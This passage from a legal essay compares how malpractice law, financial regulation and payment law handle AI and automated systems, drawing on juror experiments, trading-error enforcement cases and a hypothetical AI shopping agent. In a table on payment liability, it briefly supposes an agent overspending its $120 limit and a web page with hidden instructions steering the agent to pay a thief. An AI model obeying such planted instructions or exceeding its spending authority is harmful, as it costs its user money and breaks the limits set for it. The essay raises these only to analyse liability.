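This account assumes that juries think as the doctrine says they should. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested that assumption in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, representative by age, race and sex, and gave each of them one of four versions of the cancer case. The software recommended either the usual dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after exclusions, mainly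 of people who had failed comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts don't use juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers for decisions judged more reasonable.

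| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the usual one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the usual dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

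In the 2020 sample, Americans rated a doctor who gave the usual dose 1.22 points lower when the software had recommended an unusual dose than when it had recommended the usual one. They also considered it slightly more reasonable to accept the unusual dose than to reject it, though that difference was not statistically significant in the three later samples. Jurors seem to give doctors credit both for following custom and for following the software, so the fear that they will punish a doctor for taking unorthodox advice looks exaggerated.

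Tacconelli and colleagues treat their American results as a successful replication. The four decisions come out in the same order, but the effects are much smaller. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The later survey used slightly different wording for its question, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but it is a reason not to rely much on the exact numbers.

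A larger problem is that the participants heard no expert witnesses, as real jurors would. In most malpractice cases, a patient needs an expert to testify that the doctor fell below the standard. Where custom sets the standard, a patient who received the usual dose may never find such an expert, so the case ends before it reaches a jury. The experiments also included no scenario without software, so they can't show whether installing it raises or lowers the risk to a hospital's doctors.

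#### When the software saw it and the doctor didn't

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025) studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. They gave 1,334 American adults an account of a missed brain bleed or lung cancer and randomly assigned them to five groups, which differed in whether AI had also read the scan and whether it had agreed with the radiologist. AZmed, a company that sells such software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9 percent found against the radiologist when the AI had caught the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's warning that missing what the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

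AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly if they learned the AI's error rates. This is sensible, because if nine in ten of a program's alarms are false, overruling one hardly proves carelessness. A juror who hears only about the alarm that turned out to be right cannot know how often the program is wrong.

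A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a similar case and varied how the radiologist worked. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the scan was read once, but only 53 percent thought so if it was read twice, although the conclusion was equally wrong. Hospitals may well adopt a second reading as protection against lawsuits, even though one that changes nothing doesn't help the patient and uses time the software could have saved.

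Such findings may not last long. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI and its users are changing quickly along with the technology.

### How little the courts have decided

Researchers run these experiments partly because there are so few real cases. Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who warned of scope creep in Utah, and her colleague Neel Guha reviewed court decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). Cases about AI were so rare that they widened the search to all software. Among about 800 lawsuits, they found 51 in which software played a part in a physical injury.

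Some of the 51 cases concerned faulty hospital systems or surgical robots. Others, the closest to the unusual dose, concerned doctors who had relied on a program's advice. In one of these, a screening program classed a young man's heart as normal, and he died weeks later. Ordinary software follows steps that its programmers wrote, so an expert can often trace the error. A patient who sues over a modern AI model may find it much harder to show what was wrong with it.

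More than two years later, in September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real negligence cases about medical AI as their reason for using an invented one. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* describes a similar gap in Europe, where doctors may choose their own methods but must meet the standard of a specialist, and nobody has yet developed such a standard for the use of AI.

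Doctors could lawfully consult AI from the first day without any legislature having to act, so malpractice law looks excellent on the measures of speed used here. But it has given doctors almost no guidance on what it expects of them when they do. Precedent won't provide that guidance soon. Hand's ruling on radios came four years after the barges sank, and Helling won her case about six years after her doctors discovered the glaucoma.

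### When is it careless not to use the software?

So far, the question has been how a doctor should treat advice the software has given. As the software improves, patients will start to sue doctors who never consulted it.

They already have a striking statistic to cite. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The diagnostician starts with a short description of the patient, and a language model that holds the full case file answers questions and supplies test results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

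| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These results don't show that a doctor who misses such a case is negligent. The law compares a doctor with other competent doctors, and most of the doctors in the study got the difficult cases wrong. The patient's lawyer would have to argue that reasonable care required the doctor to consult the software.

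Under Hand's formula, the burden of a precaution includes everything that follows from it, not only the small cost of running the software, so that argument is weaker than it first looks. Suppose that 10,000 people see a doctor about vague symptoms and 10 of them have a rare, dangerous disease. Doctors catch 4 of these cases and the software catches 8. If the software also suspects the disease in 2 percent of the other patients, about 200 people have an unnecessary scan or biopsy, or 50 for each extra case found. That ratio may still be worthwhile if the follow-up is a blood test, but probably not if it is brain surgery.

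The difficult journal cases can't supply that 2 percent, because every patient in them was seriously ill. The simulation also left out much of ordinary medicine. A simulated patient gives clear answers and never forgets a symptom. The study compared the software with individual physicians, who in a hospital could have called in specialists. It measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the patient would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but hasn't given a start date. The gap between 83 and 36 percent is large enough that some of it will probably remain after accounting for these limitations, and a hospital would be unwise to ignore it.

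Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a duty to use a system should arise only when an institution has endorsed it and doctors have enough information about it to judge when to rely on it. Better statistics alone would not be enough, so doctors would not have to follow every new benchmark. But a hospital could postpone the duty by postponing its endorsement, much as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* might have escaped liability if they alone had decided when a radio became necessary.

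A custom-based standard gives the whole profession the same power. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is smarter than doctors, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. The groups may be right that such claims undervalue clinical judgement. But where the standard of care follows custom, doctors who decline to use a tool help to make it lawful not to use it.

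Doctors will probably first be held liable for not using the software in hospitals that already have it. A radiologist who never opened the AI's report on a scan would be in much the same position as the one in Bernstein's experiment, and could hardly argue that the tool was unavailable. A rural clinic that can't afford the software has a better defence, since the restatement takes account of the resources in each setting.

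### Could the standard push doctors out?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) worry about the consequences of such a duty. They argue that malpractice law will require doctors to use software once it is demonstrably better at a diagnosis. At first, doctor and software may do better together than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the software improves, a doctor who overrules it will more often be wrong and will have trouble defending the decision in court. Hospitals will then see little reason to pay for a doctor's opinion as well.

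The harm comes later, once software produces most of the records of diagnoses and outcomes that it learns from. Fewer doctors would also have the practice needed to notice the software's mistakes. A standard meant to protect patients could thus make diagnosis less safe, so Froomkin and colleagues would change it to require that doctors keep a meaningful part in the decision.

According to a short reply on Equitable Growth's website, removing doctors is probably not so easy, because they decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This argument is persuasive where there is a later check, such as a biopsy of a suspected tumour, but less so for patients whom the software classifies as healthy. If nobody examines them again, a missed disease may appear only years later, and perhaps never in the same hospital's records.

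In the juror experiments, participants tended to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting the software's advice, which supports one step in the argument. The experiments give less support to the idea that doctors will lose all freedom to disagree, because participants judged doctors about equally whether they accepted or rejected an unusual dose.

The proposed remedy can also introduce errors. Suppose that software is right in 83 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the doctor chooses those 20 no better than at random, the doctor rejects about 17 right answers and corrects at most 3 wrong ones. Involving a doctor improves the result only if the doctor can tell which answers are wrong, and this gets harder as errors become rarer. A legal requirement to keep a doctor in every decision could then remain in force after it stops being useful, as the brake pedal requirement did for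 cars without drivers.

A narrower requirement might preserve most of the benefit. Doctors could diagnose a random 2 percent of patients before seeing the software's answer, and specialists could investigate the disagreements. In a hospital system with 100,000 diagnoses a year, that would produce 2,000 independent comparisons, including some for patients the software had cleared. It would also give at least some doctors practice at diagnosing without the software.

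## How has financial law dealt with machines that trade, advise and pay?

Once software began sending orders faster than anyone could read them, financial firms could no longer keep a person in every decision, as a hospital can with a doctor. No general law required a person to place each trade, so automated trading was lawful from the start, and regulators have argued mostly about safeguards. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees markets in futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now), tried detailed rules and then broad principles for the same problem.

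### The detailed rules that never took effect

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell very fast and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC asked for views on automated trading in 2013 and proposed Regulation Automated Trading in December 2015. The proposal would have required orders to pass risk controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have required certain trading firms to register with the agency, even if they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena.

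The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records the reaction to the proposal. The agency received 54 comment letters, then 19 more after a public roundtable, and all 19 expressed concern. In November 2016 it issued a revised version that cut the three levels of control to two. Commenters sent 27 more letters, objecting to excessive detail, duplicated controls and costs out of proportion to the benefits. More than three years later, in June 2020, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the proposal.

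The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the regulation would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, although trading volumes had grown by more than half since then. His argument assumes that nobody would have revised the list, which is the unfair comparison Kaplow warned against. The list may also have aged better than Tarbert suggested. On 20 April 2020 the price of an oil contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The fall triggered the exchange's automatic brakes, which Commissioner Rostin Behnam pointed out were just the type of control the 2015 proposal had discussed.

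Much of the hostility to the proposal concerned source code and registration, which a regulator could demand under either rules or standards, so its withdrawal was not simply a defeat for prescriptive rules. People also disagreed about whether the proposal was prescriptive. Behnam noted that the commissioners of the day had approved it unanimously and called it principles-based, and that two public interest groups had complained that it was too loose.

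### Three sentences in place of six pages

The replacement applies to exchanges, and reaches trading firms only through the exchanges' own rules. Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must:

1. adopt rules for its participants that prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies caused by electronic trading
2. put every electronic order through risk controls before it can trade, for the same purpose
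3. promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption, its causes and the remedy.

An exchange complies with the first two if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" to achieve their purpose. The agency left "market disruption" formally undefined so that its meaning could develop with the markets.

The commissioners proposed these principles in June 2020 and adopted them that December, whereas the agency had spent four and a half years on the earlier proposal without adopting anything. Exchanges had until July 2021 to comply, but the principles required very little of them. The CFTC itself believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. Behnam, the only commissioner to dissent from the final version, noted that it differed from the draft by a single word and called the exercise a box that exchanges would tick automatically.

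Behnam also objected that the principles gave the agency open-ended discretion. An exchange that satisfies them today can't tell what they will require after the next accident, when officials may decide that its controls were unreasonable all along. Advocacy groups such as Better Markets worried instead that the principles were too imprecise to enforce against exchanges. The agency replied that in 2019 it had penalised a clearing house for breaching broad principles on risk management. That case shows enforcement is possible, though a clearing house's failure to estimate its losses properly may be easier to prove than an exchange's failure to foresee a new kind of software fault.

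Commissioner Dan Berkovitz voted for the principles but left open more prescriptive measures later. Another supporter, Brian Quintenz, stressed that the agency would judge an exchange by what was reasonable, not by what other exchanges did. This departs from medical malpractice law, which defers to professional custom. In practice, the industry still supplies much of the content of the standard. CFTC staff issued an advisory on volatility controls in May 2025 (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory On Market Volatility Controls*, 2025). According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Staff Urges Markets to Strengthen Volatility Controls*, the advisory reminded exchanges of the three principles and urged them to consider best practices published in 2023 by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

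Tarbert had conceded that principles fail unless a regulator can monitor firms and punish them. He relied on regular examinations by CFTC staff and on a five-member commission that would decide whether an exchange had been unreasonable. FIA (2026) reports that the agency cut its staff by 20 percent in 2025, had no enforcement lawyers left in Chicago, the centre of American futures trading, and shifted its priorities from bringing cases to issuing guidance. Five commissioners left that year, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, and the new chairman, Michael Selig, was then the commission's only member. Almendares and Gilbert's model suggests that an unenforced standard can conceal a regulator's weakness for a while, but probably not when the cuts are public.

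### Europe's list and America's market access rule

The European Union wrote more detailed rules. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It places a broad duty on firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls suited to their business. Technical standards then list what those controls must include. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market. Before an order goes out, software must check it against limits on price, value and volume, and on the number of messages the firm sends. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

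The standards prescribe the kinds of control a firm must have but let the firm set the limits. For example, a firm must have a maximum order value, but no article specifies the amount.

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a similar rule, the market access rule, for brokers that connect directly to a stock market or give customers such a connection. These brokers must set credit or capital limits in advance and block orders that exceed those limits or look wrong in price or size. The broker must keep direct control of these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Here too, the broker chooses the limits, and the controls must be "reasonably designed".

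| Law | Who must comply | What the text fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Automated Trading (never adopted) | Trading firms, brokers, exchanges | Types of control, registration, access to source code | The level of each limit |
| CFTC risk principles | Exchanges | The result, and a duty to report disruptions | Almost everything about the controls |
| MiFID II | Trading firms and trading venues | Types of control, testing, a way to cancel all orders | The level of each limit |
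| Market access rule | Brokers with market access | Some types of control, yearly certification | The level of each limit and the design |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when a faulty software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. In the days before 1 August 2012, its staff installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without counting those already filled. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

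Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software, which they believed was at fault, from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running the old function too. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight was its first under the market access rule. It was based on the design of Knight's controls rather than the size of the loss. Knight had set capital limits but had not linked them to the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, so nothing stopped the orders when the account passed its limit. Knight also had no adequate procedure for checking that staff had installed new code correctly. Before the market opened, its system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error, and nobody acted on them.

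Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, under 3 percent of what it had lost. It had been careless even though the risk of bearing such losses itself should have given it reason enough to be careful without a fine. It lacked a quick way to stop trading. If its losses mounted evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, so cutting off all trading after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The European requirement for a kill function addresses this problem directly, though the engineers would still have had to decide to use it.

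### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A European case tests the more detailed law. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the value. The *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what happened to the order.

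| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered, across 349 stocks | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks, which a trader can't override | $196 billion |
| Left after further blocks in the trading algorithm's system | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the rest was trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A human trader approved the order twice. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed all those that could be dismissed. A second window showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began selling at 08:56. The trader noticed something wrong and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. By then, an index of continental European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes, though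 the sharp drop in several markets lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring teams were no more effective than the pop-up. The usual team was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts while they phoned around the bank to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose software had filtered out most of the warnings, raised the alarm by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

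Britain kept the MiFID II requirements after leaving the EU, and Citigroup had many of the controls they call for. It limited the value of each order, but the limit was $2 billion. Because the limit applied separately to each of the 349 stocks in the basket, a trader could in theory have sold $698 billion of shares without exceeding it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, but the London desk had none.

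The FCA's fine of £27.8 million therefore rested on open-ended duties to act with due skill, care and diligence, to take reasonable care over risk management, and to have effective controls suited to the business. The FCA could judge what was reasonable by comparison with the New York desk, which also helped to set the amount. The FCA took the revenue of the London desks that used the system since May 2013, £480.8 million, and applied 15 percent for the seriousness of the breach. It cut the resulting £72.1 million by 45 percent after weighing Citigroup's past record against its cooperation and repairs, then took 30 percent off the remainder because the bank settled early.

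In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined the bank £33.9 million for wider failings between 2018 and 2022. For example, the bank had tested each system separately, which could not show how a mistaken order would pass from one to the next. Germany's regulator, BaFin (2024), fined the bank's German arm €13 million for lacking suitable limits and failing to prevent erroneous orders. The German company had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). A firm that rents an AI agent from a developer could expect to remain responsible in much the same way.

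#### What the list and the duty each contributed

The automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 percent. A firm left to decide whether it needed such controls might have had fewer. But a list of controls can't show whether a firm has set them sensibly, and the regulators needed a broader duty to penalise the firm for a $2 billion limit that was far too high.

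A firm's own limits also go out of date, as statutes do. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the price moved too far after trading began. The bank had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. If the threshold had still been 5 percent in May 2022, the bank would have sold less.

People may work around even a well-placed limit. According to the PRA, in May 2018 a European exchange rejected two matching Citigroup orders, one to buy and one to sell 3.5 million shares, because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million maximum. Citigroup staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it into two orders small enough to pass. The first went through at the end of the day with no sale to offset it and pushed up the price. Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

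Citigroup repaired the main faults within 11 days of the 2022 error. It added a $4 billion limit on whole baskets, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and restored the 5 percent threshold. The regulators took two years to publish their decisions. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, the PRA's decision was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The delay is harder to excuse because PRA supervisors had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. The regulators did not penalise Citigroup before the error, although principles-based regulation allowed them to.

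Citigroup settled, but the regulators published detailed reasons, so other banks could learn more from the case than from most negligence claims. The decisions made the standard more definite without any change to the rules. In *The Citi Fat Finger Fines and UI Design*, the law firm Linklaters found that many of the lessons repeated existing rules, including MiFID II, while others, such as the need to test across systems, were new or more elaborate.

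These cases provide little evidence about which form of law makes markets more stable. Knight and Citigroup made different mistakes in different markets ten years apart, and each was subject to both listed controls and open duties. No study seems to isolate the effect of the CFTC's principles or compare them with MiFID II. Tarbert cited research linking electronic and algorithmic trading to narrower gaps between buying and selling prices and to easier trading, but those benefits come from the technology and would exist under either form of law.

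### Advice without an adviser

Automated investment advice fitted into American law with almost no adjustment. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty to act with care and put the clients' interests ahead of their own. The Supreme Court recognised this duty in 1963 in a 1940 statute, which does not require the adviser to be human. When companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront began to manage portfolios by software around 2010, they registered as ordinary investment advisers. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that the usual duty applied and suggested how such advisers could meet it without talking to the client.

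The staff suggested, for example, that firms design online questionnaires to catch contradictory answers, but did not prescribe the questions. A client might say that she will need her savings next year and also that she is happy to risk half of them. A human adviser would ask what she meant, while a badly designed program would average the two answers and recommend something unsuitable.

Enforcement has since dealt more with what firms told clients about their software than with the quality of its advice. In 2018 the SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000 for falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for a type of trade that can cancel a tax benefit. Such trades occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in its tax programme. Charles Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 for not telling clients of its automated service that, by its own analysis, the cash it held for them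 would reduce their returns in most market conditions.

A case against the investment firm Two Sigma in January 2025 came closer to defining careful use of a model. The firm paid $90 million in penalties after it left known weaknesses in its models unrepaired for years, during which an employee changed some of the models without authorisation. The case settles that an adviser must repair a serious fault it knows about, but not how hard it must look for faults. That question matters more with AI models whose reasoning nobody can read directly.

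In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on predictive analytics, which would have covered software that steers investors' behaviour, such as an app that learns which notifications make a customer trade more. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing it would no longer have been enough. Brokers and advisers objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and that firms would abandon useful tools because they could not prove them free of conflicts.

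The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, under new leadership. The agency gave no reason specific to this proposal, stating only that it did not intend to issue final rules. Advisers still owe a fiduciary duty, but that general duty leaves open when a disclosure that few customers read is an adequate cure for software designed to influence them, a question the proposal had tried to answer.

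#### The Consumer Duty

Britain's reliance on principles was criticised after the 2008 financial crisis, but it has since adopted an even broader principle for retail customers. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA has said it will apply this duty to AI, along with existing rules that make named senior managers accountable, and that it does not plan separate rules for AI.

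Under the duty, a bank whose chatbot explains loans has to make sure that the answers are accurate, that customers understand them, and to check whether some groups, such as people with poor English, end up with worse loans than others. The bank has to keep checking after launch, because a new version of the model may explain the same loan differently. As long as the bank keeps measuring the results, the duty covers changes in the software that a single approval would miss.

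Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman but can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty itself, so the Duty's meaning depends heavily on what the FCA publishes and enforces. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and called for stress tests of how banks and markets would cope with an AI-driven shock. The committee was worried about possible harm, which it did not claim to have measured.

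American bank regulators had earlier taken a similar approach to models generally. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people other than a model's developers test it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep it under review. The guidance is fairly easy to apply to a model that predicts loan defaults. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that an outside company updates, because the bank may not know what changed and a conversation often has no single correct answer to compare with the output.

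### An AI agent buys a pair of shoes

Payment law is harder to apply to machines, because some of its most precise rules assume that a person acts at the moment of paying. Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 while she is at work. The agent picks a pair at €110 from a shop she has never used and submits her card details. Her bank has to decide whether to approve the payment.

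EU law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online purchase, the bank must also make her aware of the amount and the payee, and the resulting code must work only for that amount and payee. This prevents a criminal from using her approval of a €110 payment to take €1,100. It also prevents her from giving the required approval before an AI agent has chosen the shop and the price.

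There are several ways round this, none of which fits very well:

- The agent can send her a notification, and she approves the purchase with her fingerprint. This is plainly lawful, but the agent then only shops, and she still pays.
- The bank can use an exemption, for example for payments up to €30, for payees she has already marked as trusted, or for purchases its fraud checks rate as low risk. The first two don't cover these shoes, and the third is for the banks and payment companies to choose, not for her or the agent.
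- She can authenticate once when she gives a merchant permission to charge her later, as she would for a subscription. That works if the agent always buys from one shop, but not if it chooses among hundreds.

She could also give the agent her password and access to her phone. Authentication would then succeed, but she would probably have broken her duty to keep her credentials safe, and the bank might refuse to refund her if anything went wrong.

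American law doesn't generally require this kind of authentication, so the agent could pay more easily. The difficulty is deciding afterwards who bears the loss from a wrong payment. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If she gave that person her card or code, the person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. The table shows how these rules might apply to an agent.

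| What went wrong | Likely position of an American debit card customer |
|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong size within the budget | Authorised, so she has to rely on the shop's returns policy |
| The agent spends $1,200 when the limit was $120 | Probably authorised as far as the bank is concerned, because she gave the agent her card |
| A web page with hidden instructions makes the agent pay a thief | Her best claim, but the bank may answer that she gave the agent access |

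The second and third answers are uncertain because the Act refers to a "person", which includes a company but not a program. A court could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, like a browser, or treat the company that runs it as the person to whom she gave her card. She is likely to lose either way in the second row, but the result in the third may depend on whether the court thinks the agent or the thief started the transfer. The contract to buy the shoes is less of a problem, since a model statute that nearly every state has adopted has recognised contracts made by "electronic agents" since 1999.

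EU law is better prepared in one respect. A customer who agrees in advance to a card payment without knowing the exact amount has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the merchant charges more than she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending and the circumstances. This standard could naturally apply to an agent that overspends, but it covers only payments that the merchant starts, and the agent's purchase may not be one of them.

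Card networks have responded faster than legislatures. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes that let an agent pay with a digital token in place of the card number. The token can be tied to a particular agent and carry spending limits, so software can block a $1,200 purchase when the customer allowed $120. Google published a protocol the same year in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy. In effect, the customer writes a prescriptive rule for each task. The record would help to prove what she authorised, but it can't change who bears the loss under the Act. The networks can also revise their terms without asking her.

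Official fraud statistics do not yet seem to separate purchases by AI agents from other online payments, so nobody can say whether agents cause more wrong or fraudulent payments than people do. A regulator that wanted to compare them would first have to make banks record which payments agents made.

The CFTC faces the same problem of identity. In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums, and the agenda for the 28 October forum covered whether and how its rules apply when agents trade on someone's behalf (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026)). CFTC Chair Selig told the forum that existing rules assume regulators can identify each participant and its role. He gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries, and asked whether its developer should register and who is responsible for its trades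 (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026)). He also warned that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way at once.

Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig asked the industry how to proceed. The agency decided in 2020 not to require automated traders to register, partly because the firms held no customers' money. That reason does not apply to an agent that holds and trades its user's assets. The three principles the agency adopted instead bind only the exchange, which may receive an order without knowing whether a person or a program decided to send it.

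## Was it the form of the law that made the difference?

Neither form has been reliably faster. Germany wrote detailed rules for driverless cars in under three years, and Britain will need about as long just to settle what its more open test means. But Germany and Britain, like most of the places compared so far, differ in many ways besides the form of their laws, and some of those differences may matter more.

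### Other reasons why some places moved first

The most obvious other factor is where the companies are based. Cruise began driverless service in San Francisco before Austin, despite California's stricter permit requirements. The company was based in San Francisco, so its engineers could test the cars on the streets outside.

Roads and markets differ too. Arizona had a driverless service two years before Texas, although both states regulated lightly. Waymo had chosen the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide, straight streets and little rain.

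American juries can award much larger damages than European courts usually do, so fear of lawsuits might have been expected to keep driverless taxis out of the United States. It didn't, but it may help to explain what companies do after a crash. When California suspended Cruise, the company also stopped in Arizona and Texas, where the law let it continue. Another injury could have put it in front of a jury that knew about the first. (Cruise also had a reputation to protect, so this is only a guess.)

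The regulator's staff and powers probably made more difference than the form of the law. Germany's transport ministry and NHTSA both worked with detailed rules, but NHTSA's procedure for changing them is much slower, as the brake pedal requirement showed.

The same form of law can also produce opposite results, depending on political will. Utah and Illinois both reserve certain kinds of care for people with a licence, but Illinois banned AI therapy while Utah let software renew prescriptions.

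With so few jurisdictions, no statistical method could separate these explanations from one another or from the form of the law. Older fields offer somewhat cleaner comparisons.

### Nursing homes in Australia and America

In 1987 Australia began to inspect nursing homes against 31 broad standards, which governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One required a "homelike environment" and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. By 1986 American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to check, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most of them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems in *The Politics of Legalism*. They had expected the Australian standards to be too vague for inspectors to apply consistently.

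They tested this in 50 Australian homes. A senior nurse rated each home during the official inspection, without discussing it with the government's team of two or three. The nurse and the team each graded every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same grade for the homelike environment in 88 percent of homes, and the reliability of their total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

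American studies had found much less agreement between inspection teams:

| Where | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of all the violations found |
| Tennessee | 21 | A day apart | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | At the same time | Both teams cited 58% of all the violations found |

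The gap between the countries is smaller than it looks from these figures. The Australian percentage includes cases where both sides passed the home, while the American ones count only violations. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 of 500 rules and have 5 in common. They agree on 94 percent of the rules but on only 14 percent of the violations that either team cited. The best American result also came from simultaneous visits, as the Australian one did.

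Even so, easy passes don't explain the Australian result, because 12 of the 31 standards were each met by fewer than half of the homes, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. An earlier Wisconsin project, which doesn't rely on comparing two countries, also suggests that the number of criteria matters. Pairs of professionals rated nine American homes on just 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78, but their ratings had little relation to the number of violations that government inspectors had found.

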